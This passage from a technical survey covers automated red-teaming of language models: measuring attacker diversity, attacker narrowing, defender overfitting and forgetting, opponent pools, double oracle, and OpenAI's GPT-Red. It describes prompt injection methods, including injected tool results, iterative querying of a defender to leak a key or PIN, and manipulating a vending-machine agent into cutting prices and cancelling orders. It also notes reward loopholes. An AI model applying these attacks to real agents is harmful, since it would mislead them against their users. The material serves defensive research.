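PIPETTE-Red uses the same score as a reward. The attacker earns a bonus of $1 - E$ for a successful attack with score $E$, and no bonus for a failed one. A successful attack that the dictionary explains almost completely, with a score of 0.9, earns a bonus of 0.1, while one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. The program rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the old strategies, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to a technique it had dropped.

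This attacker's dictionary eventually reached a score of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B. The attacker also produced the largest collection, 8,299 attacks, and training on it gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four comparisons, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The result fits the idea that variety helps, but the collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled them. He and colleagues have not checked the language model's ratings against human ones, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the difference.

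### Counting techniques

Dictionaries learned from different attackers' outputs are hard to compare. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) instead uses a fixed list of prompt-injection techniques, with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 more specific forms. It reports coverage, the share of entries on the list for which an attacker succeeds at least once.

Coverage and success rate can rank attackers differently. In tests on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI covered more than 90% of the techniques, and no other attacker covered more than 65%. But an attacker trained by reinforcement learning had the highest success rate when all used equal compute. Damianakis and Psounis also cite an earlier system in which a search that only refined known attacks had a 45.5% success rate and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had a 40.0% success rate and found 81.

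AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it works through the same list when it writes its attacks. To reduce the circularity, the researchers labelled every attacker's successes from the text alone, ignoring the intended technique. They also compared attackers at equal numbers of successes and measured variety with embeddings that don't depend on the list. Even so, a measure based on a fixed list can't count a technique that isn't on it.

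Damianakis and Psounis cite another case in which repetitive attacks seem to have hurt a defence. Researchers added attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker to a model's training data, and most of those attacks followed one of two templates. Attacks from an unseen family then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. OpenAI's GPT‑Red also narrowed to a few strategies when it trained against a single defender, so the problem is not limited to small academic models.

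### What to record for each test case

Developers can't reconstruct most of this information later from the text of an attack, so they should save it when they generate the case.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Detector version | The exact model and any filters around it. If the defender is a language model, also its instructions and tools. |
| Threshold | The threshold, the score the case received, and the false positive rate at that threshold on a named set of harmless inputs. |
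| Judge | The judge's version, the goal and criterion it applied, and the result of a separate check that the case is a real instance. Note whether a person reviewed it. |
| Attempts | All attempts on the scenario, including failures, the number of successes, the limit on attempts, and whether the attacker stopped at its first success. Keep records of unsolved scenarios too. |
| Nearest earlier case | The most similar case in the collection, the similarity score, the method that produced it, and whether both cases use the same technique. |

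When the detector changes, developers should rerun the stored cases and add the new scores without overwriting the old ones. A valid case stays valid after an update if the policy hasn't changed, but it may no longer be hard.

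## Overfitting to one's own adversary

An attacker that keeps repeating itself has usually adapted too closely to one opponent, and a defender can likewise adapt too closely to one attacker. Researchers often use "overfitting" or "collapse" for any of four separate failures, each of which needs its own test.

| Failure | What the training curves show | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker narrows to a few tricks | The attacker's success rate keeps rising | Measure how much its attacks on the same goal differ |
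| The defender learns the tricks instead of the harm | The defender resists nearly every training attack | Use attacks from a source it never trained on |
| The defender forgets earlier attacks | The defender does well against the current attacker | Rerun the attackers from earlier rounds |
| The two sides cycle | Success rises and falls again and again | Test every saved attacker against every saved defender (cross-play) |

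The curves are a poor guide because they only compare each side with its current opponent. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a study of simulated predator and prey robots, distinguishes local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, from historical progress (against earlier opponents) and global progress (against all possible opponents). Nobody can test a robot against every possible opponent, so the study estimates global progress by testing robots against opponents from separate training runs.

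Most of these problems were known before anyone trained language models this way. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020), a review of programs that evolve by competing, lists overspecialisation, forgetting and cycling. It also lists disengagement, in which one side is so strong or so weak that the other has nothing to learn from it. A GRPO attacker whose attempts all fail likewise learns nothing from the detector.

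### Measuring the attacker's variety

Chris Tava of Microsoft measured narrowing in two studies in November 2026. Both use the training round described earlier, with 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours and a reward only for success. The attacker is Qwen2.5-14B, and the defender is Phi-4-mini, a language model that answers requests.

To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other behaviours after every update. An encoder turns each attack into an embedding. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average cosine distance between pairs of valid attacks for behaviour $b$ after update $u$. This distance is zero when two embeddings point in the same direction. Attack diversity retention is then

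$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that variety.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports three co-training runs, each with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, a retention of 0.60. A further set of attacks from the three final attackers gave retentions of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The share of behaviours on which the first attempt succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

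Retention fell unevenly. In two runs it first rose well above 1, and in all three it took 10 to 12 updates to drop below 0.75. After eight updates it was 1.08, 0.84 and 0.79, so anyone who checked then might have concluded that there was no problem. Tava decided when to stop after seeing results below 0.75 in every run, so the paper's confidence intervals may be too optimistic.

The other study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compares three versions of the training, or arms, to look for the cause. One updates the defender after every second attacker iteration, one freezes the defender, and one updates the defender but halves the attacker's learning rate. The table shows each arm's success rate, which is the share of all test attacks that succeed against the untrained defender.

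| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success rate at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success rate at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Co-training seems to preserve variety at iteration 12, but by iteration 24 the gap with the frozen arm has almost closed, and the rest could be chance. The early gap probably also overstates the benefit, because the co-trained run's retention of 0.891 was unusually high. Tava's three earlier runs also updated the defender, and their retention at the same point was only 0.70 to 0.76. The frozen arm was still well below all four runs.

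The attacker with the halved learning rate kept more variety partly because it had learned less. Tava also compared the arms at checkpoints where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded. Average retention there was 0.93 with co-training, 0.75 with the halved rate and 0.68 with the frozen defender, though each figure averages at most four checkpoints.

### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

Suppose an attacker uses two styles equally often against a defender that never changes. Style A succeeds 60% of the time and style B 50%. The average success rate is 55%, and the standard deviation of the 0-or-1 rewards is about 0.5. Under GRPO, style A's average advantage is about (0.60 − 0.55)/0.5 = 0.1, and style B's is about −0.1. Because style A works slightly more often, training makes style B rarer, even though style B works half the time.

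To estimate the speed roughly, suppose each update multiplies a style's share by its success rate and then rescales the shares to add up to one. The ratio of A to B then grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 each time. Style A makes up 90% of attacks after 12 updates and 99% after 24. By then the attacker has lost nearly all its variety, while its overall success rate has risen only from 55% to just under 60%.

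The advantages also change as style A becomes more common. Once it makes up 90% of attacks, the average success rate is 59%, so style A's average advantage is only about 0.02 and style B's is about −0.18. Tava recorded a similar pattern in the co-trained arm. Attacks with the most common four-word opening had average advantages of 0.07 to 0.28 in iterations 9 to 14. From iteration 17 their average was near zero, while the remaining attacks averaged −0.12 to −0.18 for several iterations.

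Only the KL penalty pulls the attacker back towards its original mix of styles, and Tava gave it a weight of 0.005. By the formula that applied to AdvGame, a difference of 0.1 in average reward would let the odds of style A over style B grow by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.005} = e^{20}$, or almost 500 million. GRPO's normalised rewards change the exact number, but a penalty this weak would hardly slow the narrowing.

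### Six possible causes

One of the six explanations Tava considered for the loss of variety was the program's choice of training examples. The program trains on at most 512 attacks per iteration, picked at random from those with a nonzero advantage, and an unlucky selection could favour one kind of attack. This explanation fails because the selected attacks were about as varied as the full set, with ratios of 0.98 to 1.01.

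Very large updates aren't the main cause of the attacker's loss of variety, because the arm with the halved learning rate had only small updates and still lost about 30%. The frozen arm had the largest updates, in its first two iterations, and these may have made its attacker lose variety sooner. Freezing the defender can't explain those early updates, because the frozen and co-trained arms had identical settings until after iteration 2.

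Part of the drop comes from the measure, because longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings and the average attack grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, final retention was 0.68 instead of 0.552 with co-training, 0.57 instead of 0.519 with the frozen defender, and 0.84 instead of 0.705 with the halved rate. Other measures can understate the loss of variety. A count of shared three-word phrases showed none, even though by the end at least 80% of attacks in the co-trained and frozen-defender arms opened with the same four words.

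The attacker narrowed just as far against a defender that never changed, so an adapting defender isn't necessary for the narrowing. An adapting defender could still contribute, because fewer kinds of attack work as it learns to refuse more of them. Tava's defender updates were small, at about 12 optimisation steps each, and heavier defender training might have a larger effect.

That leaves two compatible causes. One is that some kinds of attack work better than others regardless of the training. Tava matched each new attack to the most similar one from the previous iteration for the same behaviour. If the earlier attack had succeeded, the new one succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often. This held in every arm, both just after a defender update and between updates. Attacks with the most common opening also succeeded more often, by 5 to 16 points.

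The reward could then turn this edge into a narrower range of attacks by making successful attacks more likely. Successful attacks were less varied than attacks in general at all 72 updates of the three earlier runs. But Tava didn't measure whether an update made a given attack more likely. If it did, styles that were common among the successes should have become more common in the next iteration. The correlation between a style's share of the successes and its growth in the next iteration was 0.30 to 0.65 in the new arms but close to zero in the earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). Changing only the reward would settle this, but Tava has not run that experiment.

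Each arm ran once, all from the same seed. This matters because the co-trained and frozen arms already differed by 0.16 in retention at iteration 2, when their settings were still identical. One classifier judged every attack, with no human check, and one encoder measured all the distances. The advantage of the favoured attacks could therefore come from bias in the classifier rather than a weakness in the defender. Tava specified the main comparison, at iteration 12, in advance but added most of the other analyses later.

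Other experiments support the finding that an attacker narrows against a fixed defender. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker this way for Self-RedTeam, 86.3% of its attacks used the same one of 35 tactics, although it started from varied requests. Their co-training result differs from Tava's, however. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the attacks stayed varied throughout training. The difference could come from Self-RedTeam's reward for keeping a request's intent, its private reasoning (variety was much lower without it), or Tava's small defender updates. Self-RedTeam's run may also have been too short to show narrowing, since Tava's co-trained attacker looked varied at the halfway point too.

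### When the defender learns the tricks

An attacker that uses a narrow range of attacks gives the defender a shortcut. If nearly every harmful request is framed as fiction, the defender can score well by refusing fiction, without getting better at recognising harm.

Such a defender can look much safer in training than it is against other attacks. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-14B on fixed attacks, and it soon gave almost no harmful replies in training and refused more attacks than the self-play version did. Yet half of the disguised attacks in the separate WildJailbreak benchmark still worked against it, though even more worked against the original model.

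Tava's co-trained defender shows a similar gap. Its training examples pair a refusal with a harmful answer to the same attack. In the last five rounds, the defender favoured the refusal more strongly than the original model did on every pair that Tava checked. Yet 57% to 65% of the attacker's new attacks succeeded in the final iterations. A model can favour the refusal more than before and still write the harmful answer, so the training score may also have been too easy to satisfy.

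Overfitting shows up most clearly when a defender improves much more on some attacks than on others. After Bullwinkel et al. co-trained a defender with a 14B attacker, the defender's failure rate on harmful prompts in WildGuardTest fell from 23.7% to 1.7%. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks in a different style, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel et al. suggest that the gap may be due to the attacker's narrow range of fictional framings. They also stop training once the attack reward levels off, because continuing could make the defender overfit to those framings. He et al. suspected a similar effect in agents trained on repetitive prompt injections.

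Harmless requests that use the disguise provide another test, since a defender that has learned to refuse the disguise will refuse them too. Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender did refuse more of these requests after training, but this is weaker evidence than the DAN result, because a defender that had become more cautious in general would do the same.

### What a power-grid detector forgot (2024)

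Forgetting is easiest to see in an older experiment that used a real detector and the same simulated power grid as Chen and colleagues. *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (Aslami, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained the attacker and detector strictly in turn. An attacker learned to beat the original detector, the detector retrained on that attacker alone, a new attacker learned to beat the retrained detector, and so on for four rounds. Each detector started from the previous one's weights, in the hope that it would keep what it knew.

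They then tested every detector on every attacker. The table shows how often each detector correctly identified the point under attack, in percent. The detector in the last row trained on all the attacks together. The attacker in the last column trained against the original detector and the four retrained ones.

| Detector | Synthetic attacks | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 | Attacker trained on five detectors |
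|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.6 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 10.8 | 22.8 | 15.7 |
| After round 1 | 23.6 | 56.6 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 18.1 | 6.0 |
| After round 2 | 19.0 | 38.6 | 68.6 | 2.4 | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| After round 3 | 16.0 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 72.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| After round 4 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 83.1 | 1.2 |
| Trained on all attacks | 75.4 | 98.8 | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 21.7 |

Retraining made the detectors worse at catching older attacks, even as accuracy against the latest attacker rose from 56.6% to 68.6%, 72.3% and 83.1%. A single round of retraining cut accuracy on the synthetic attacks from 71.6% to 23.6%. Accuracy on attacker 1 fell from 56.6% to 38.6%, 25.4% and 19.2% as the detector was retrained on later attackers. Aslami and colleagues calculate that accuracy fell on average by a factor of 1.7 after one further round, 2.3 after two and 3.1 after three.

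Training one detector on all the attacks at once solved the forgetting. Synthetic attacks made up 80% of its training attacks, and attacks from the four learned attackers made up the rest. It beat every other detector in every column, including the original detector on the synthetic attacks it had specialised in.

The scores near 100% are weaker evidence of the detector's ability than they seem. Aslami and colleagues attribute them mainly to a lack of variety in the attacks, which meant the detector had already seen much of the test data in training. They also used a single starting condition for the grid, and a simulated run contains only 83 checks, so differences of a few points mean little.

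In the last column, the detector trained on all attacks identified the new attacker's target only 21.7% of the time, even though that attacker had never trained against this detector. Joint training stopped the detector from forgetting known attacks but didn't teach it to recognise tampering in general, which a developer who tested only for forgetting would have missed.

Retraining in sequence doesn't always cause this much forgetting. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail classifier that learned ten types of jailbreak one after another, without starting over, and reports that it didn't forget the earlier ones. This was an easier test than the power-grid one, because the ten types were fixed in advance, while the power-grid attackers could search for whatever the latest detector had forgotten.

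### Cycles without lasting gain

An attacker can succeed by reusing old attacks if the defender has forgotten how to detect them. The power-grid attackers seem to have done this. Attackers 1 to 4 behaved much alike, yet each beat the latest detector, whereas the attacker that faced all five detectors behaved differently. Aslami and colleagues suggest that the first four exploited the forgetting, so they had little need to develop new attacks.

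If old attacks keep coming back, the attacker and detector can both keep changing without either improving. The training curves then rise and fall, but they can also do so when there is real progress. During OpenAI's self-play, the attacker's success rate against one defender dipped each time the defender learned to resist the attacker's latest strategy, then recovered. OpenAI considers this pattern healthy, but the endless cycle in the earlier game with two detectors and two attacks would also produce it.

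Cross-play can be used to distinguish improvement from cycling. If the attacker is improving, its later versions should beat defenders from every stage of training. If it is cycling through the same strategies, a late version will do well against some old defenders and badly against others. OpenAI ran this test and found that later attackers were almost always better against all the saved defenders. This is good evidence that the attacker wasn't cycling, at least on the one type of task tested.

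A developer can also count cycles. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. They defined a cycle as three programs of which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When each new program had to compete against as many as ten of its predecessors instead of only the latest one, the number of cycles fell by 77%. The same definition would work for any contest in which each pair of opponents has a clear winner. Attackers compete only against detectors, however, so a developer would look for cycles of four instead, like the one in the two-by-two game.

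### Is one weakness enough?

Narrowing arguably doesn't matter. One reliable attack is enough to show a company that its detector isn't safe to release. Exploitability also depends only on the attacker's best response. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) similarly distinguishes self-play in general, which looks for the most robust solution, from a search for every way to beat an opponent. OpenAI found that attackers trained against a fixed defender did better against that defender, though they did worse against others and were more likely to repeat one strategy.

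The argument assumes that the attacker narrows to the worst weakness, but it may narrow to the first good one. Tava's arms allow a direct check because every attacker was tested against the same untrained defender. The attacker in the frozen arm had trained only against that defender, and it narrowed earliest. By iteration 24, 67% of its attacks worked, compared with 84% for the co-trained attacker, which had trained mostly against updated versions of the defender. With one run per arm, this result could be luck, and it conflicts with OpenAI's experience, but it shows that an attacker can settle on a few tricks while better ones exist.

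The three runs in Tava's earlier study also suggest that training doesn't always find the single worst weakness. In one run, 79% of successful attacks at the end used a hypothetical or fictional framing. In another, 32% did, and three other styles each made up at least 17%. The runs should have looked more alike if they had all found the same worst weakness.

Variety can also improve the search itself. Kumar and colleagues normally keep a collection of programs that behave differently and improve each within its own category. When they made all the programs compete for a single place, the search produced weaker programs, even though its only goal was to beat a given set of opponents. A mediocre program may be a step towards a much better one, but a search that keeps only the current best discards it.

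Even if an attacker finds the weakness that is easiest to exploit, others remain. Late in training, attacks with the common opening succeeded about 60% of the time in the co-trained and frozen arms, and attacks without it still succeeded about half the time. A defender that learned to block only the common opening would therefore remain almost as vulnerable as before. A success-only reward also favours the attack that works most often, even though a rarer failure could do far more damage.

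A narrow attacker can therefore prove that a detector fails, but its success rate is only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. Training several attackers from different seeds is an easy way to check how loose that bound is. If they all find the same attack with similar success rates, it is more likely to be the detector's worst weakness. If they find different attacks, as Tava's did, there are probably more.

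## Training against a pool of opponents

If separately trained attackers find different weaknesses, a defender needs to train against all of them. A defender that trains only against the latest attacker may forget how to resist earlier ones, as the power-grid detectors did. Developers can prevent this with an opponent pool, a set of earlier or different models from which they draw training opponents. The defender keeps losing reward to old attacks from the pool until it can resist them.

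The developers must also decide how often each opponent appears. The table below adds a third detector and a third attack to the earlier two-by-two game. Each number is the percentage of attacks that evade the detector.

| | Attack A1 | Attack A2 | Attack A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector D1 | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Detector D2 | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| Detector D3 | 30 | 45 | 50 |

Suppose a company trains its defender against all three attacks equally often. D1 lets through 35% of attacks on average, D2 about 38% and D3 about 42%, so the defender learns to use D1. An attacker that always uses A2 then gets through 60% of the time, even though A2 was in the pool. The defender would have done better if A2 had come up more often in training.

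### The double oracle algorithm

Double oracle is a method for choosing the members of the pools and their weights. It needs two programs, called oracles, one to find the attacker's best responses and one to find the defender's.

1. Give each side a pool with a single strategy in it.
2. Solve the game as if these pools contained every possible strategy. This gives each side an equilibrium mixture over its own pool.
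3. Find each side's best response to the other side's mixture, this time allowing any strategy at all.
4. Add both best responses to the pools and go back to step 2. Stop when neither one improves on the current mixtures.

The algorithm starts from D1 and A1 and solves the three-by-three game in four rounds. The fifth column shows how often attacks get through in the small game, and the sixth shows how often the best of all three attacks would get through.

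| Round | Detectors in pool | Attacks in pool | Defender's mixture | Evasion in the small game | Evasion by the best attack | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | A1 | D1 | 10% | 60% | A2 |
| 2 | D1 | A1, A2 | D1 | 60% | 60% | D2 |
| 3 | D1, D2 | A1, A2 | 37.5% D1, 62.5% D2 | 35% | 41.25% | A3 |
| 4 | D1, D2 | A1, A2, A3 | 50% D1, 50% D2 | 40% | 40% | nothing |

In round 1 the defender already has its best response to A1, so only the attacker gains a strategy. Round 3 is the two-by-two game again, with the same mixtures and the same value of 35%. A3 gets past the defender's mixture 0.375 × 35 + 0.625 × 45 = 41.25% of the time, which is more than 35%, so it joins the pool. D3 stays out because it would let through 37.5% of attacks when the attacker splits evenly between A1 and A2, which is also more than 35%.

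In round 4 the defender needs a new mixture. If it uses D1 with probability $p$, it does best by making A2 and A3 equally successful:

$$60p + 20(1-p) = 35p + 45(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.5$$

A2 and A3 then each evade detection 40% of the time, and A1 only 30%. The attacker's equilibrium mixture is 20% A2 and 80% A3. Against this mixture, D1 and D2 each let through 40% of attacks, and D3 lets through 49%. Neither side can improve, so the value of the full game is 40%. The defender's exploitability was 20 percentage points in the first two rounds, 1.25 in the third and zero in the fourth.

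The method never added D3 to the pool, and leaving out strategies in this way saves work in larger games. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced double oracle for a robot that has to cross a room while being seen as little as possible by hidden sensors. With two sensors and 100 possible locations, the opponent has 4,950 possible placements, and the robot has a vast number of paths. A route planner can find the best path against any mixture of placements without listing all the paths.

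### How long it takes, and when it stops too early

Double oracle always finishes if the number of strategies is finite, because every round except the last adds at least one new strategy. But it can take a very long time. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which two players each pick a number. The higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players pick the largest number allowed. But the best response to a pool is never more than one above the pool's largest number, so the pools approach the equilibrium one step at a time. If each player sets the number through 20 yes-or-no choices, there are about a million numbers, and double oracle needs hundreds of thousands of rounds on average from a random start.

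An arms race between attackers and detectors could plausibly behave like this if a slightly better disguise is always the best response to the latest detector. Each round would bring progress but still leave the defender far from equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm say that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds usually produce strong play, even in very large games.

For language models and most other large systems, nobody can compute an exact best response. Developers train an approximate one with reinforcement learning, an approach known as policy-space response oracles. The stopping rule then becomes less reliable. If the attacker's training had not found A3 in round 3, the algorithm would have stopped there and reported a value of 35%, although A3 gets through 41.25% of the time.

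### Two early studies of security alerts

In 2018 and 2019, two groups applied these ideas to security centres, where analysts have more alerts than they can inspect. In both studies, a detector raises the alerts, but the defender being trained is a separate program that decides how to use the analysts' time.

*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested a system that US defence agencies were considering. About 1,919 alerts arrive every hour, and the regular analysts can inspect only 1,920. The defender can make 28,800 additional inspections over two weeks. The attacker sends extra alerts to build up a backlog, and the centre considers an average wait of more than four hours unacceptable.

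The researchers froze the defender and trained an attacker against it. The defender looked robust as long as the attacker had no more resources than the defender. With 28,800 extra alerts to send, the attacker never pushed the wait above three hours in 500 simulated runs. With a budget 10% larger than the defender's, it pushed the wait above four hours in 22% of all hours, even under a daily limit.

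But the simulation also made the attacker send alerts in blocks of 60, a restriction a real attacker wouldn't face. The defender adds inspections in blocks of the same size because an extra analyst has to stay for at least 15 minutes. When Shah and colleagues allowed the attacker blocks of 30, it learned to send small bursts that made the defender use far more inspections than the bursts required. Once the defender had run out, the attacker sent the rest of its alerts, and the wait exceeded four hours in 12% of all hours.

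They then added episodes with this attacker to the defender's training, as in double oracle. The retrained defender tolerated a larger backlog before it called in help, and it kept the wait below two hours 95% of the time. New attackers, some of which could send alerts one at a time, did no serious harm. More training would never have exposed the original weakness, because the first attacker could not send 30 alerts. Any pool has this limit, since its members can only use moves that the simulation allows.

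Tong, Laszka and colleagues ran the complete algorithm in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019). Their defender chooses which alerts to inspect, and an attack succeeds if the defender inspects none of the alerts it triggers. The attacker knows the defender's mixture of policies but not which policy the defender will draw in the current round. A linear program solves the small game, and reinforcement learning finds the best responses. The algorithm usually stopped within 15 iterations, although it wasn't guaranteed to stop because there are infinitely many possible policies.

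In a test with seven kinds of network intrusion, the trained defender did about 50% better than one that divided its inspections equally among the types of alert. A defender that followed the detection software's fixed priorities did even worse than the one that divided them equally, because the attacker could choose attacks that triggered low-priority alerts. In a second test with credit card fraud, the trained defender usually beat the alternatives by at least 25%.

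These results assumed that the defender knew the attacker's budget, which a real defender seldom does. Tong and colleagues therefore tested defenders that had misjudged it. When a defender trained for a budget of 120 faced an attacker with 60 or 180, its losses in the intrusion test rose by only about 5%. In the fraud test, a wrong estimate raised losses by less than 10%.

They also swapped the trained attacker for simpler ones. The defender still did best in the intrusion test, but in the fraud test an older method called RIO did 8% to 13% better against an attacker that greedily chose the most damaging attacks. However, an attacker that adapted to RIO could worsen RIO's results by almost 18%. The small table has the same trade-off. The equilibrium mixture lets through 30% of A1 and D1 lets through only 10%, so a company sure of facing A1 would be better off with D1.

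All of these tests kept the list of possible attacks fixed. They show that the defender can cope with wrong assumptions about the attacker's resources or habits, which is easier than coping with a technique missing from the model.

### GPT-Red's training loop

OpenAI's GPT-Red uses a pool on a far larger scale, though its defenders are language models rather than detectors. Each attempt uses one defender from the pool, and the attacker and defenders learn at the same time. Unlike double oracle, GPT-Red doesn't solve a game over the pool.

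GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and its pool included OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5 itself. OpenAI describes the training as a loop with seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, the files that go with it and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal such as making the defender leak a secret key. GPT-Red also sees some context, such as the user's last message.
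3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The program scores both sides, checking whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender finished the original task.
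7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

The validity check in step 4 limits what the attacker can change. GPT-Red may change a single tool result or a few unimportant files. For example, it can rewrite the text of one web page, but not the search tool that returned the page. Without this limit, it could earn rewards by editing parts of the task that no real attacker could reach. The check uses both ordinary programs and language models, and it can also reject attacks that are too long or in the wrong format.

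OpenAI considers these checks highly effective, but bases this on a qualitative assessment and gives no error rate. Some loopholes survived in its experiments. In one example, the defender's instructions ban symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counts as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly use such ambiguous cases. These cases earn the attacker a reward without showing that the defender would do anything harmful.

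GPT-Red also trains on jailbreaks, which are scored with a rubric that measures how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The program rejects attacks that supply the harmful material and only require the defender to translate it or change it in a similar way, since the reply would give the user nothing new. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images than on text-based prompt injection, which is the subject of most of the published results.

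### Querying the defender

In step 3, GPT-Red writes an attack to a file and passes the file to a tool called defender_model, which inserts the attack in its intended place and runs the defender. The tool returns what the defender did, along with feedback from judges and often the probabilities the defender gave to each token. GPT-Red can edit the file and try again, or write a program that tests many variants at once. In one case it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

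OpenAI tested the value of this feedback with an attacker that had no special training. One version used the tool to refine a single attack over several queries, while the other made the same number of independent attempts. The version with the tool succeeded in a larger share of test cases, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

GPT-Red therefore adapts both between attempts, as training changes its weights, and within a single attempt, as the tool lets it adjust to a particular defender. This probably makes it a tougher opponent than most outsiders, who usually can't see token probabilities or an agent's complete record of actions.

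### Why the pool has many defenders

A varied pool gives the attacker less reward for settling on a few tricks, as it often did in OpenAI's early runs with a single defender. Suppose a trick works 90% of the time on one of nine defenders and never on the other eight. Across the pool, it succeeds only 10% of the time. The attacker does better if it first uses the query tool to find out what the current defender is vulnerable to.

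The pool needs defenders with different weaknesses. If it held nine near-copies of one model, a trick that worked on one would probably work on all of them, and the attacker could keep earning reward without varying its attacks. OpenAI found it especially useful to include models that were highly robust to different types of attack.

To see whether the attacker was adapting to its opponents, OpenAI trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, then tested the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Attacks that succeeded against one defender often failed against the others, which OpenAI interprets as a sign that the attacker had learned to inspect each defender and tailor its attack.

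This is reasonable evidence that the attacks vary across defenders, but weak evidence that they vary against any one defender, because the attacker could have learned nine narrow tricks and how to choose among them. Variety against one defender matters more to a company that wants to protect a single model. OpenAI says that GPT-Red's attacks also differ strongly within the same environment, but it bases this on reading examples rather than on a measurement like Tava's retention score.

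In a separate experiment, OpenAI tested whether the attacker needs to learn by training a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a frozen language model instructed to attack, the same kind of model with the query tool, and an attacker trained through self-play. The defender that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust, judging by its average resistance to direct prompt injections it hadn't trained on. The result supports training the attacker, at least for this type of attack. The experiment doesn't show whether the size of the pool matters, because it didn't vary how many defenders each attacker met.

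### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against an agent running on GPT-5.1, using scenarios from a public competition in indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red had not trained on any of these scenarios. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and human red-teamers in 13%.

Training accounts for only part of this gap. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when limited to a single attack without querying the target. It did much better with the query tool, and GPT-Red did better still. The size of the gap also depends partly on how many attempts each side could make, because the measure is a share of scenarios.

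OpenAI cautions in a footnote that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is generally better than people, who may come up with scenarios or classes of attack that it never considers. The competition couldn't test this ability because it fixed the scenarios and goals in advance. GPT-Red does sometimes find unfamiliar kinds of attack. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that GPT-Red had discovered prompt injections that copy themselves from agent to agent in simulations.

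Two smaller tests were closer to practical use. In one, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent in ten scenarios that involved stealing data. It made about as much progress as GPT-5.5 on the easy scenarios, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones. In the other, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an expensive new item and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

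### How well GPT-5.6 resists

After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This figure isn't comparable with the 84% above, which counts scenarios rather than attempts and involved an older model and a different type of attack.

A rate of 0.05% means one success in 2,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.9995^{1000}$, or 39%. The rate also varies with the kind of attack. One of OpenAI's test sets contains attacks that imitate the model's own private reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, which still leaves a failure rate of about 4%.

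GPT-Red was trained only against older defenders, not GPT-5.6, though it could adjust its attacks on GPT-5.6 through the query tool. In double oracle, GPT-5.6 would be the defender's new response to the attacker pool, and the next round would train a new attacker against it. Without that round, the 0.05% failure rate applies only to an attacker from the previous round.

OpenAI kept several of the indirect prompt injection test sets out of GPT-5.6's training. Robustness here is the defender's average success rate.

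| Test set | Contents | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | The more successful half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks | Robustness above 50%, at most 89% |
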